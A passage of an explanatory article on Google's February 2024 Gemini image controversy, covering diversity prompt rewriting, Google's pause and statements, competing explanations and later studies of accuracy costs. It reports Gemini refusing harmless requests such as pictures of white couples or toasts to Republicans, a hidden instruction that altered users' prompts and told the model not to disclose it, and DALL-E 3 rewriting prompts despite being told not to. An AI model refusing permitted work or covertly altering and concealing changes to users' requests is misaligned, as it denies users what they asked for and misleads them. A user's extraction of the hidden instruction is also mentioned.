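# The Google Gemini image generation controversy of February 2024 and its consequences

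## What Gemini produced and how Google responded

In February 2024 Gemini, Google's AI chatbot, produced pictures of Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers, a Black woman as an American Founding Father and a woman as pope. It also refused some requests for pictures of white people but accepted the same requests for other groups. Users posted the results on X, and on 22 February Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, a pause that lasted six months. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the biased responses were "completely unacceptable". The argument over what had gone wrong later figured in US federal rules on "unbiased" AI.

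Google had opened the chatbot to the public in March 2023 under the name Bard, as its answer to OpenAI's ChatGPT. It added image generation on 1 February 2024, the date on Google's *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features* (2024), and renamed the chatbot Gemini a week later. The pictures came from Imagen 2, a text-to-image model, which is an AI system that produces a picture from a written description. (Some later papers name Imagen 3 as the model that failed. Google's own account names Imagen 2, and Imagen 3 reached Gemini only with the relaunch in August.)

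Google's launch announcement, *Bard's latest updates*, listed these safeguards: limits on violent, offensive or sexually explicit content, filters against pictures of named people, and a digital watermark. It did not mention any adjustment to the race or sex of the people shown. Google had been more cautious in 2022. According to the Associated Press, its Imagen researchers wrote that year that such tools raised concerns about "social and cultural exclusion and bias", and those concerns informed Google's decision not to release a public demo of the first Imagen. The pressure to release grew after ChatGPT appeared.

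### From the first screenshots to the pause

The first complaints concerned images of ordinary present-day people. Adi Robertson reports in *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* that a former Google employee posted results for prompts such as "generate a picture of a Swedish woman". Nearly all the women appeared to be people of colour. By 20 and 21 February users were requesting historical subjects, including the Founding Fathers, Vikings, popes, medieval British kings and German soldiers. Elon Musk, who owns X and a rival AI company, joined in and spread the complaints further.

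Most of this evidence came as screenshots, and the Associated Press could not verify which prompts had produced the most notorious ones. Journalists reproduced some of the results. A colleague of Robertson's asked Gemini's mobile app for a German soldier from 1943 and got what looked like a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. Robertson asked for a US senator from the 1800s and got what appeared to be Black and Native American women, with a caption describing the senators as "diverse", although no woman served in the Senate until 1922. But when Robertson asked for the Founding Fathers on 21 February, almost everyone in the pictures was a white man, so requests for that subject did not go wrong for every user. Google was saying by then that it was working on changes, which may explain part of the difference.

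Google replied twice that day. Jack Krawczyk, Gemini's product lead, wrote on X that the company designed its image generation "to reflect our global user base" and would keep doing so for open-ended prompts, such as a person walking a dog. He added that historical contexts "have more nuance to them" and that Google would tune further for those. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) reproduced the post. The company's communications account said that a wide range of people was "generally a good thing", but that Gemini was "missing the mark here". Both replies defended the aim and conceded a fault only in historical pictures, and neither mentioned the refusals.

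Google announced the pause the next morning, Thursday 22 February, exactly three weeks after the launch. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024) quotes the company's statement that it would "pause the image generation of people" and re-release an improved version "soon".

### Two separate faults

Google's fullest explanation followed on 23 February, from Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president who ran its search engine. Google had "tuned" the feature to avoid known traps and to work for users all over the world, wrote Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Someone who asks for football players may well want a range of people. Someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get exactly that. Two things had gone wrong:

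- The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".
- Over time the model became "way more cautious than we intended" and refused some harmless prompts entirely, because it wrongly treated them as sensitive.

Gemini's first fault was in its diversity tuning, meaning any adjustment that makes an image generator show people of varied race or sex when the prompt does not specify them. This fault produced images of the wrong people. The second fault was over-refusal, which left the user with no image. Public debate treated the two as one problem, but fixing one would not necessarily fix the other.

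The reported refusals do not follow any obvious rule. According to a New York Times article carried by the Bangkok Post, Gemini drew Chinese couples and Black couples on request but not white couples. The refusal message stated that Gemini could not make images "based on specific ethnicities and skin tones", although it did so for the other two requests. The user whose images of German soldiers became famous was also refused at first, and got them after misspelling the word as "Solidier". A filter that looked for particular wording would behave this way, but Google's explanation does not describe how its filters worked. On 23 February, after the pause had begun, the Associated Press asked for pictures of the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests and Tiananmen Square and got none. One of those refusals cited the "trivialization of sensitive topics", which suggests that the subject, and not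 just the pause, was a reason for refusing.

Raghavan named none of the prompts. He wrote that Google did not want Gemini to refuse pictures "of any particular group", which seems to acknowledge the refusals to show white couples, but he did not explain why Gemini refused requests for some groups so much more than others. The Associated Press called the explanation "partial", which seems fair.

### How a few added words change a picture

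Developers tune for diversity because a text-to-image model learns from huge collections of captioned pictures and tends to repeat or exaggerate their patterns when the user leaves a detail open. Robertson cites a Washington Post investigation in which "a productive person" came out white every time and almost always male, while "a person at social services" came out as a person of colour. Brookings cites a Bloomberg analysis of another generator, Stable Diffusion, which showed chief executives as white men and criminals as dark-skinned men. Developers also have a more commercial reason. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* (2024) argued that, because the chatbot often has no information about the user, a varied set of pictures is more likely to include one that suits them.

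A developer could change the defaults by training on different pictures, but that is slow and expensive. Prompt rewriting is cheaper, because it leaves the image model alone and changes the text that goes into it. OpenAI introduced a version in July 2022, Ars Technica recounts, which added words such as "Black", "female" or "Asian" out of the user's sight. In general it works like this:

1. The user asks for a picture of a person and says nothing about race or sex.
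2. Software, often a language model that follows the developer's written instructions, adds such details to the request. It may write several versions with different details in each.
3. The text-to-image model receives the rewritten text and draws what it describes.
4. The user sees the pictures, usually without the added words.

If the added words are "South Asian woman", a request for "a person walking a dog" becomes "a South Asian woman walking a dog", which still gives the user what they asked for. If the same words are added to "a German soldier in 1943", the image model receives a request for a South Asian woman in the German army of 1943. The model may draw her very well, but the mistake was already made in step 2. Neither prompt mentions race or sex, so a rule that adds variety wherever the user has not specified them treats both prompts alike, even though the army and the year in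 the second largely determine the soldier's race and sex.

A better rule has to account for what the context implies. Ars Technica suggested an instruction to add nothing when the prompt concerns a historical subject. That would cover the soldier and the nineteenth-century senator, provided the software recognises them as historical. It would not fix the refusal to show white couples, which needs some other explanation because the user had specified race and left no detail to fill in.

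Much of the coverage implied more certainty than the evidence supports about how closely Gemini followed this scheme. Google disclosed that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people, that the tuning missed some cases, and that Imagen 2 made the pictures. Raghavan did not specify in his post whether the tuning worked by rewriting prompts, and he quoted no instructions. Platformer treated rewriting as established. Ars Technica wrote more cautiously that Gemini "seems to" insert such terms, relying partly on an X user who claimed to have coaxed a description of the system out of Gemini itself. That is weak evidence on its own, since chatbots can invent such descriptions. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* also noted that Google had not confirmed the instructions.

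The most detailed account is *Google's Culture of Fear* by Mike Solana, who is openly hostile to Google's diversity policies and relied on anonymous employees. According to the article, Gemini sent each picture request to a smaller language model used only to rewrite it. That model had been trained on examples that another model generated from a pages-long diversity "preamble". "Show me an auto mechanic" became several requests, including one for an Asian mechanic laughing in overalls and another for an African American woman with a wrench. The image model then checked the requests against safety rules, drew the pictures and checked those as well. This account fits the pictures people saw, and Gemini probably did rewrite prompts, but the specifics depend on sources whom outsiders cannot question.

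### Shares, apologies and promises

Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI division, DeepMind, said at a trade congress in Barcelona on 26 February that he hoped to have the feature back "in the next couple of weeks, few weeks", according to Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024). Mobile World Live reported that he called the feature "well-intended" but said it had been applied "too bluntly".

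Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 4.5% that day. The Asia Business Daily's *Google's Image Generation AI's Absurd Response "Nazi Army = Asian Race"* put the loss at about $70 billion. Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* put it at $96.9 billion, or 5.4%, counting from the day of the pause. The S&P 500 index lost 0.3% over the same period, so the fall was mostly specific to Alphabet. These figures don't show how much of it was due to the images and how much to wider doubts about Google's place in AI. The shares later recovered, and Fortune (2026) reports that they had risen by about 65% by the end of 2025, thanks to the Gemini 3 model and a viral image generator.

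Pichai wrote to employees on the evening of 27 February. Albergotti (2024) published the full memo in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’*, and Google confirmed it. The memo covered Gemini's pictures and its text answers, some of which were in dispute by then. Pichai wrote that some responses "have offended our users and shown bias" and that "we got it wrong". He did not say whom the bias was against. Hetzner (2024), in *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias*, paraphrased the memo as an admission of favouritism toward ethnic minorities, which goes further than Pichai's words.

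Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, was blunter at an event in San Francisco. "We definitely messed up", he said, and he blamed "mostly" a lack of thorough testing, according to a 4 March report, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). Brin also said that Google did not know why its model "leans left in many cases" and had not intended it. He thought Gemini was already at least 80% better on the test cases Google had covered, but that figure excludes anything Google had not thought to test. Solana's anonymous sources, however, said the team had heard warnings about "overdiversification" before the launch. If they are right, Google failed to act on what people inside already knew, and more testing might not have helped.

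Google cut some trust and safety jobs at about the same time, but the evidence does not support a connection to the Gemini controversy. Bloomberg's *Google Trims Jobs in Trust and Safety* (2024) reported that fewer than 10 people in a team of about 250 lost their jobs, none of whom worked directly on Gemini. Google described the cuts as long planned. Meanwhile, it was asking others in the group to stand by over the weekend to test Gemini's outputs.

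### The relaunch and what became of the remedies

The pause on generating pictures of people was expected to last a few weeks but lasted six months. In mid-May a Google spokesperson confirmed that the feature was still off, according to Creative Collaboration's *Google still hasn’t fixed Gemini’s biased image generator* (2024). On 28 August Google announced that it was bringing Imagen 3 to Gemini and would begin restoring the feature (SiliconANGLE, 2024). It was available at first only to paying subscribers and only in English.

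In his memo, Pichai promised structural changes, updated product guidelines, improved launch processes, "robust evals and red-teaming" (standard tests and deliberate attempts to make the system fail), and technical recommendations. Some of these are easier for outsiders to check than others.

- **Structural changes** did follow. In April Google moved its Responsible AI team from its Research organisation to DeepMind, as SiliconANGLE's *Google announces huge company shakeup* (2024) reported, and in October the Gemini app team joined DeepMind too. But Pichai, in *Building for our AI future*, presented the April changes as a way to simplify decisions and work faster, and Google's *The AI opportunity* gave better feedback loops and faster deployment among the reasons for October's. A link to the February failure is plausible and no more than that.
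- **The launch process** looked more cautious from outside. In February Google had offered pictures of people free in most countries at once; in August it started with a limited early-access version.
- **Testing** certainly took place, since Bloomberg quoted an internal email that asked for volunteers for "rapid adversarial testing". Google's *New in Gemini*, the relaunch announcement, also mentioned improved evaluation sets and red-teaming exercises. It gave no results.
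- **Guidelines and technical changes** rest mainly on Google's word. The announcement promised "clear product principles" and ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, depictions of minors and excessively violent or sexual scenes. It did not explain how Gemini would now decide when a picture should show a range of people.

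## How critics and defenders explained the failure

Google said its tuning had missed some cases and its model had become too cautious, but this did not explain why it had released the feature in that state. Over the following weeks, commentators blamed Google's political culture, rushed engineering, poor use of AI ethics, or a system that lacked judgment. Several blamed more than one of these.

### Ideology and company culture

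By the time of the pause, Morris reported, critics including Elon Musk were calling Google "woke". The election forecaster Nate Silver put the charge more carefully on 23 February, in a post that the technology analyst Ben Thompson reproduced in his newsletter, Stratechery. Silver wrote that Gemini was "behaving exactly as instructed". He argued that anyone could have predicted the results, because asking for Vikings or ice hockey players was "the base case, not an edge case". He questioned how a company worth $1.8 trillion had approved them.

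Many critics blamed Google's culture. The Wall Street Journal's editorial board blamed "groupthink" in *Google’s Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and thought the engineers might have seen nothing wrong with showing historically white figures as minorities. Quillette's *Google and the Gemini Debacle* (2024) suggests that this culture might keep employees quiet, because Google discourages politically incorrect remarks and even an employee who did not fear dismissal would have little reason to risk speaking up.

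The argument gained force when users turned from Gemini's pictures to its text. BGR's *Social Justice Activism Has Made Google Gemini Into A Laughingstock* (2024) quotes the question from the most famous exchange, which Silver posted: "Who negatively impacted society more, Elon tweeting memes or Hitler?" Gemini answered that it was "not possible to say". It noted that people had criticised Musk's tweets as insensitive and that Hitler's actions had led to millions of deaths, then left the judgement to each individual. Another user reported that Gemini called the same comparison with Barack Obama "inappropriate".

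Kleinman reports in *Why Google's 'woke' AI problem won't be an easy fix* that Musk found Gemini's responses "extremely alarming", because Google would build the tool into products that billions of people use. She also reports that Gemini was asked whether it would be acceptable to misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a prominent transgender woman, if that were the only way to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Gemini answered "never", but Jenner disagreed.

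Pairs of mirrored requests are better evidence than a single odd answer, since a chatbot's replies vary between attempts. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected many such pairs in *The Gemini Incident Continues* and considered Gemini's unequal treatment of them the central problem. Tim Carney of the Washington Examiner found another pair, which Ross Douthat cited in The New York Times' *Should We Fear the Woke A.I* (2024). Megan McArdle, a Washington Post columnist, tested the chatbot by requesting toasts to politicians, according to RedState's *Even WaPo Admits Google's AI Bots Are an Absolute Disaster* (2024).

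| Gemini agreed to | Gemini refused to | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Argue for being child-free | Argue for having a large family | Carney, in The New York Times |
| Toast Democrats, including Ilhan Omar | Toast any elected Republican McArdle tried, including Brian Kemp | McArdle, in RedState |
| Argue that rights come from a social contract | Argue that rights come from God | Mowshowitz |
| Write a birthday toast to Elon Musk | Write one to Tucker Carlson or Jeff Bezos | Mowshowitz |
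| Advise on earning money from Ethereum, a cryptocurrency | Advise on mining Bitcoin | Mowshowitz |

Silver thought Gemini's answers matched "the politics of the median member of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors". Douthat considered "woke A.I." simply a technical description of the product.

The text answers changed Thompson's mind. When the dispute concerned only pictures, he had accused Google of timidity, saying it was distorting history because it feared bad press. He now reasoned that a timid company would not openly express such contested opinions, so there had to be another cause. He compared Google with Microsoft, whose long success with Windows had left its managers unable to see that the iPhone had beaten them. Google's search monopoly, he argued, had protected a different delusion, that the company had "the obligation to tell users what they ought to believe". Thompson wanted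 Google to remove the employees who were pursuing a political programme and the managers who had let them, "up to and including CEO Sundar Pichai".

Silver wanted Google to withdraw Gemini altogether and publish a full account of the failure. He also objected that the software changed users' words without telling them, a complaint that does not depend on anyone's politics. In an essay quoted in *Centrist*, a digest by the Post Editorial Board (2024) of the New York Post, he wrote that this "could reasonably be described as promoting disinformation".

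Former employees supported the cultural explanation in *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024), an article for The Free Press. Shaun Maguire, a partner at Google's investment arm from 2016 to 2019, said he "was not shocked at all" by the pictures. He described colleagues who threatened to quit unless the firm hired more women as senior partners. David Kiferbaum, a business manager until 2023, described pressure to recruit minorities after Google fired James Damore, an engineer who had criticised its diversity policies. Others said engineers had to list the "DEI impact" (the effect on diversity, equity and inclusion) of even tiny software fixes. An unnamed former AI researcher called the model "just a reflection of the people who trained it".

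This testimony is mostly about hiring. Maguire had left the company's investment arm five years earlier, and a spokesperson there called his claims "baseless and factually inaccurate". The requirement to list a "DEI impact" comes closest to product work, but it doesn't show that anyone intended Gemini to produce images such as female popes. Some critics also exaggerated the problems with the images. The Journal's editorial board wrote that Gemini never drew Vikings as white and refused to draw white people, including George Washington, but some users got images of white Founding Fathers.

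Gemini's text answers should also be judged separately. Mowshowitz, a harsh critic, thought its much-mocked reply about whether paedophilia is wrong was reasonable, because it distinguished attraction from action. He found that Gemini equivocated about almost everything, including whether it is right to tell the truth. When Ajit Pai, a Republican former chairman of the US telecoms regulator, asked Gemini to compare him with Hitler, it gave an equivocal answer, as it did for every other chairman. The Musk–Hitler answer is therefore weaker evidence of political bias than it looks, and may have come from a general tendency to avoid judgments.

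The mirrored requests are harder to dismiss, though some do not fit a left-right pattern well. Gemini wrote a toast to Musk, and it is not obvious why a progressive would prefer Ethereum to Bitcoin, unless it is because of the electricity Bitcoin mining uses. Google was also changing the system as people tested it. Mowshowitz later got a toast to Bezos and a half-hearted case for having children that included a warning about the environment. Still, McArdle's toasts and Carney's request suggest that Gemini leaned left, and Sergey Brin admitted that it did. There is much less evidence that Google's staff intended this.

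Employees also told Solana that the team had received warnings, which conflicts with the claim that nobody at Google spotted the problem. Even Solana concluded that ideology was "only a symptom". He thought the bigger problem was that "nobody's in charge", which let activists influence products because no manager would overrule them. Google's culture may therefore explain why the warnings had no effect. It explains the pictures less well, because Meta's image generator made similar mistakes, as Thompson acknowledged a week later in Stratechery's *Aggregator’s AI Risk*.

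### Haste and faulty engineering

Albergotti rejected the political reading, writing that the controversy "isn't really about bias". He blamed technical errors in fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves, and in the software guardrails around the model. He argued that nobody at Google had meant to draw a female pope or equate Musk with Hitler. In his account, the company had tried to reduce bias but made mistakes because competition had forced it to develop products faster than it was used to, and it could fix them. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson also blamed haste.

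Later reporting supports part of this. Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025) says a Wired investigation found that early versions of Google's chatbot and image generator had produced "comically bad" racial stereotypes. If so, the engineers were trying to correct a fault they had seen themselves.

Haste might explain the text answers as well. In his follow-up, Thompson quotes Daniel Gross, an investor in AI companies, who said a model can drift to the left without anyone planning it. Gross said that much online text already leans slightly left, and that the end of training has an especially strong effect on a model. At that stage, companies pay people to write or grade answers. A few words in the instructions can bias these workers, and the bias can grow if they see one another's grades. Gross compared the process to stretching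 a tight sheet over a bed, where pulling down one corner makes another pop off.

Mowshowitz had a good reply on the pictures. If software asks for diversity in every image request, whether or not it makes sense in context, absurd results are easy to predict. And he thought a decent remedy was cheap:

1. Leave the user's request unchanged at first.
2. Ask the text model how often a given kind of person would appear in the scene described.
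3. Add variety only as far as that answer allows.

The text model would accept almost anyone as a dog walker, but very few people who were not white men as a German soldier in 1943. Mowshowitz guessed that he and one engineer could build a version of this check in a day that was right about 99% of the time, using one extra query per picture. His estimate is untested, but it makes the absence of any such check harder to excuse.

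A technical fault can also reflect a value choice, because engineers decide which errors to look for and how many of each kind to tolerate. A team that worries a great deal about showing too few Black doctors, and hardly at all about showing too many Black Vikings, will catch the first mistake and release the second, even if nobody on the team wanted it.

An X user claimed to have extracted a short instruction from Gemini that, if genuine, contained both a value choice and an engineering fault. Thompson reproduced the wording and thought it "certainly matches the output". It directed the system to "explicitly specify different genders and ethnicities terms if I forgot to do so", and added that all groups should be "represented equally". Equal representation is a value choice because it differs from the actual make-up of most professions and most countries. The missing exception for historical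 scenes is an engineering fault. The instruction was also written as if the user had asked for it and directed Gemini not to reveal it, which supports Silver's complaint about altered prompts.

Albergotti is probably right, then, that nobody intended the worst pictures. But bias may still have played a part, since speed explains why Google did not catch its mistakes but not why so many of them went in the same direction.

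### AI ethics misapplied

Some critics concluded that the whole field of AI ethics was an embarrassment. Margaret Mitchell, who founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her, argued in an essay for Time that Google had failed to apply what the field teaches. Her main concept was foreseeable use, the ways people can be expected to use a product. In her view, designers should plan for these uses before release by asking who will use the system and for what, how it could serve them well, and how people might deliberately misuse it. They should then work through the likely errors in each context, paying particular attention to groups that face discrimination.

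Mitchell thought the Gemini team had done the last part largely right. It had foreseen that the model might over-represent white people in neutral or positive situations, and had probably built a component to show darker skin. It had not planned for people who wanted historical pictures, so it applied a "one size fits all" approach to every request. She suspected that fear of bad publicity had decided which problem got attention. Google was already notorious for photo software that had labelled Black people as gorillas, so a bias towards white people was a more obvious danger to its reputation than a picture of an Asian knight.

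This explanation accounts for the pictures better than the others do, because it covers both what the team got right and what it missed. Mitchell also claimed that Google had given too little power to the people best at foreseeing uses, but she described this as a guess, and she had an interest in the claim as a specialist whom Google had dismissed. Solana's sources said that the Responsible AI team had championed the diversity system and that about half of the engineering hours went into it, so people responsible for ethics apparently did have influence. They may have lacked the skills Mitchell had in mind or had different aims.

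Mowshowitz found Mitchell's proposed system "eminently reasonable". It would work out what the user wants, provide it, and refuse only what is actually harmful. But Gemini had classed many harmless requests as harmful and overridden clear ones. He argued that competence would not have been enough, because Google also had to intend to honour users' requests. This argument applies more to the refusals than to the unwanted variety, since forgetting about historical scenes is an oversight, while a message telling the user that a white couple is off limits looks more like a policy.

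Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Kleinman that there is no single answer to what such a system should produce, and called Google's promise of a fix within weeks "a bit presumptuous". She suggested that Google might ask users how diverse they would like a picture to be, though Kleinman saw obvious problems with that too. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at Surrey University, thought the problem was deeply rooted in both the training data and the software on top of it.

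Replacing the data is not a simple fix. The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* describes Google's earlier attempt to improve its facial recognition data, which caused controversy because the company gave gift cards to homeless people with dark skin. Its lesson is that both the models and the repairs are brittle, which is a different explanation from hostility to white people.

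The six-month pause suggests that Luccioni judged the timetable better than Google did, but her reason does not apply to every picture. Although there is no correct answer to what "a doctor" looks like, there is one for a German soldier of 1943, and a check like the one Mowshowitz proposed could find it.

### Missing judgment and disputed standards

When no simple rule settles which answer or depiction suits a request, people use their judgment. Kleinman wrote that human history and culture contain "nuances which we know instinctively and machines do not". On this view, Gemini failed because it could not tell when variety was reasonable.

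McArdle at first suggested that the model was immature. It "takes decades", she wrote, for a human to become an adult who knows instinctively to diversify images of doctors but not of Nazis, and perhaps Google, anxious about ChatGPT, had released a model that was not yet fully "grown up". She drafted this explanation on a Friday but abandoned it in the full column, which the Washington Post published the following Tuesday. A shortened repost by OODA Loop includes the passage in a way that makes it read like her conclusion. The full column went on to discuss Gemini's text answers, including its refusal to write toasts for Republicans. Immaturity might explain clumsy answers, but not obviously a preference for one party.

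The explanation also has a technical weakness. Language models had already learned a good deal about who served in which army. Mowshowitz argued that Gemini had this kind of common sense and that Google "bypassed" it with an override.

McArdle's comparison also obscures a difference between her two examples. In the soldiers' case, nearly everyone, including Google, agreed that a picture of a historical army should look like that army. Gemini failed to apply that standard, and better software can correct that failure.

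With images of doctors, people disagree about what the right racial mix is. The images could reflect the profession as it is, which in the United States means mostly white and Asian doctors, as McArdle noted. They could reflect the general population, or give every group an equal share. Or they could be what she called "a little aspirationally overrepresentative", so that Black and Hispanic children can imagine themselves in the job. More capable software would produce whichever mix Google chose, but it could not establish that the choice was correct. Testing could not do so either, because errors can only be measured against a standard someone has already chosen.

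People who agreed that a picture was wrong could also disagree about why. According to Solana, members of the Gemini team came to think that their real offence was insulting people of colour by showing Black and Asian people as Nazis. Solana and Mowshowitz thought the offence was leaving white people out. The team members' reported view would require fixing only the pictures of villains, while Solana and Mowshowitz's would also require changing the pictures of Vikings and popes, and the refusals.

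Thompson thought no company could settle such disputes for everybody. A search engine lets the user choose from many links, whereas a chatbot gives one answer, and "it is impossible for that single answer to make everyone happy". Google could delete its diversity instruction and show whatever the training data produced, but then different people would be unhappy. He therefore wanted "an open market of alternatives", including open-source models that anyone can run and modify. Google and OpenAI could give their own models any viewpoint they liked, and users who objected could choose another model. The Journal's editorial board similarly trusted competition more than regulation.

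He later suggested that Google could offer the choice inside its own product. Google would publish a collection of system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives with every question, and select one for each user based on their interests, location and preferences.

This answer is reasonable for the doctors but not for the soldiers, because what soldiers looked like in 1943 does not depend on who is asking. Thompson conceded that personalised systems might be even better than today's feeds at giving people the "wrong" beliefs they want. Mowshowitz shared this worry about bubbles and preferred to treat chatbots more like search engines, which mostly provide what the user requests. Relying on competition is also difficult because, according to Thompson's own analysis, people complain about Google and Facebook but few of them look for an alternative.

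## What the evidence shows on the points in dispute

Several of these disagreements depend on factual questions that reporters and researchers have since investigated. One is whether other companies' generators made the same mistakes, which they should not have if the cause was specific to Google. Another is whether a generator without diversity tuning is neutral. If it were, Google could have fixed the problem by switching the tuning off.

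### Was Google unusual?

OpenAI was already rewriting prompts when Google launched its feature. When OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 3, became part of ChatGPT, Casey Newton of Platformer noticed that the chatbot added gender and racial diversity to his requests. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, read the rewritten prompts when they tested DALL-E 3 that spring. The software changed "a group of rich people" to a "diverse group of elegantly dressed people" outside a mansion but added no such word to "rich people", so it was apparently reacting to wording. Even with "diverse" in the prompt, slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures of the group showed a range of skin tones.

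DALL-E 3 also rewrote prompts when users told it not to. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, Hammad and Sowah (2025) submitted the prompt "A Doctor" through OpenAI's developer interface, which returns the rewritten text. The rewritten prompt described a South Asian woman with a stethoscope. When they added that the prompt was fully detailed and should not be modified, the system still rewrote it, this time to describe a Middle Eastern man in his forties.

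Meta's and Adobe's image generators made historical errors closer to Gemini's. A week after Google's pause, Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (2024) reported that Meta's Imagine produced images of Black popes and diverse Founding Fathers. The prompt "A group of people in American colonial times" produced images of Asian women, and "Professional American football players" produced images of women only. Albergotti (2024), in *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini*, found similar mistakes in Adobe's generator. The Decoder's *Firefly follows Google's footsteps in creating AI images that distort historical reality* reported that these included Black soldiers in Nazi Germany. Adobe replied that Firefly was not "meant for generating photorealistic depictions of real or historical events". That defence is weak if Adobe could foresee that people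 would ask for such pictures anyway.

These results count against explanations that depend on something only Google had, such as its search monopoly or its managers. They are weaker evidence about motive, because the same wrong picture could come from conviction, fear of bad press or a borrowed technique. Companies that hire from the same pool of engineers may share political assumptions, and they had all faced the same press criticism of stereotyped pictures. The systems were not fully independent either, since Adobe had trained Firefly partly on rivals' AI images, as Bloomberg's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* (2024) revealed.

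Meta's generator also made mistakes that one would not expect from a progressive programme. Thorbecke reported for CNN, in *Meta’s AI image generator really struggles with the concept of interracial couples*, that it had trouble drawing partners of different races. Crude tuning on top of a model that had learned stereotypes seems to explain both kinds of error better.

The comparison with Meta's Imagine helps less with Gemini's refusals. Axios reported that Imagine blocked certain words, including "Nazi" and "slave", but blocking words is different from drawing Black couples and declining to draw white ones.

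Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem could be solved with "a lot of work", and that Google's team probably lacked the resources to do it properly in the time available. This supports the view that haste was to blame, though Willner was judging Google from outside. Unlike more generated images, internal records might settle the question of motive, especially records of the instructions each company wrote for its software and the errors its testers looked for before release.

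### Must diversity cost accuracy?

The factuality tax is the loss of historical accuracy caused by an instruction to diversify images. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured it in four steps:

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, proposed historical events and groups of people who took part in them.
2. The researchers retrieved Wikipedia passages, from which GPT-4o labelled the races or sexes that took part and the one that predominated. They kept 756 entries, 600 on race and 156 on gender. Two people checked 130 of them and judged about 93% correct.
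3. DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 drew each group, with and without a phrase encouraging diversity. The researchers tried two such phrases.
4. Software classified the faces by race and sex, and the researchers compared the results with the labels.

The test did not include Gemini because of Google's pause. The table gives DALL-E 3's results for race, with ranges covering the results for the two phrases. "Races present" is the share of seven racial categories that a picture correctly included or left out. "Excess diversity" is how many more categories appeared than history supports, as a percentage of the seven.

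| Request to DALL-E 3 | Races present, accuracy | Predominant race, accuracy | Excess diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.9% | 77.4% | 19.0% |
| With a diversity phrase | 56.4–56.6% | 72.2–72.3% | 28.4–31.0% |
| Phrase plus step-by-step reasoning | 62.9–64.8% | 77.9–79.1% | 21.1–23.5% |
| Phrase plus facts a language model recalled | 60.9–66.1% | 77.1–80.0% | 22.0–26.3% |
| Phrase plus facts from Wikipedia | 68.6–69.5% | 78.2–81.1% | 14.4–15.0% |

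The diversity phrases lowered DALL-E 3's accuracy on which races were present by about eight points. Stable Diffusion's accuracy fell less, from 63.7% to about 60%. Wan and colleagues also report a 182% rise in divergence from the true level of diversity, but that figure averages race with gender, and DALL-E 3's excess gender diversity started at only about 5% and roughly quadrupled. One row of the gender results is also identical for both image models, which looks like a copying error, so the race figures are safer to rely on.

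A third of the racial categories were wrong even in pictures made from plain requests, so the phrases worsened an existing weakness, though not always. When a phrase made the pictures more racially diverse, accuracy fell in 64% of cases and held steady or improved in the rest.

The proposed remedy was to give the system the historical facts first. A language model stated who had taken part, either from memory or from Wikipedia, and added this to the image request. With facts from Wikipedia, DALL-E 3 was more accurate than it had been without any diversity phrase. This result probably overstates the method's benefit, because the researchers used the same retrieval process to make the labels, so the system was given nearly the same information it was scored against. Facts from memory are a fairer test. With those, DALL-E 3 was more accurate than with the plain request for one diversity phrase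 but not for the other.

Asking the language model to reason step by step recovered much of the loss, but not all of it. Sometimes its reasoning correctly identified that only men had been present, then planned how to change this because its instructions asked for diversity. This fits Mowshowitz's view that Google had bypassed its model's common sense.

DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 are now old, so the size of the loss is a historical measurement. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, tested nine generators, including newer ones, with a set of 60 prompts called DivBench. Twenty prompts, such as "farmer" and "CEO", leave race and sex open. The other forty imply one or the other, as "pope" and "samurai" do. The researchers generated 100 pictures per prompt and used two scores:

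- Precision is the share of the groups shown that belong there. If a generator draws both male and female popes, it shows two sexes where only one is right, and its precision for sex is one half.
- Recall is the share of the groups that belong there that actually appear. If it draws only male chief executives, its recall for sex is one half.

Nearly all the models had high precision and poor recall, so by 2025 too little diversity was the more common fault. Firefly, the exception, added the most inappropriate diversity but still got the best combined score, because that score counts both errors equally. Someone who considers inappropriate diversity, such as a female pope, worse than too little diversity, such as a row of identical chief executives, would rank the models differently. Some of the labels are also debatable. For example, "olympic medal winner" appears among the prompts with a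 fixed race.

Friedrich and colleagues then used a language model, Llama 3, to identify which details each prompt left open before software rewrote it. They took a majority vote over several answers. With this step, Stable Diffusion 3.5 improved on both scores and beat Firefly on both. The method closely resembles the check Mowshowitz had proposed. The results support his claim that such a check would work, but not his guess of 99% accuracy.

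There is also a mathematical argument that accuracy and diversity must conflict. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FACT-OR-FAIR*, scored models on questions drawn from 19 US statistics, such as which group has the highest employment rate. Their diversity score is 0 if a model always names the same group and 1 if it names every group equally often. Suppose each question has k possible answers and the model is right a fraction a of the time. Its diversity score can then be no higher than

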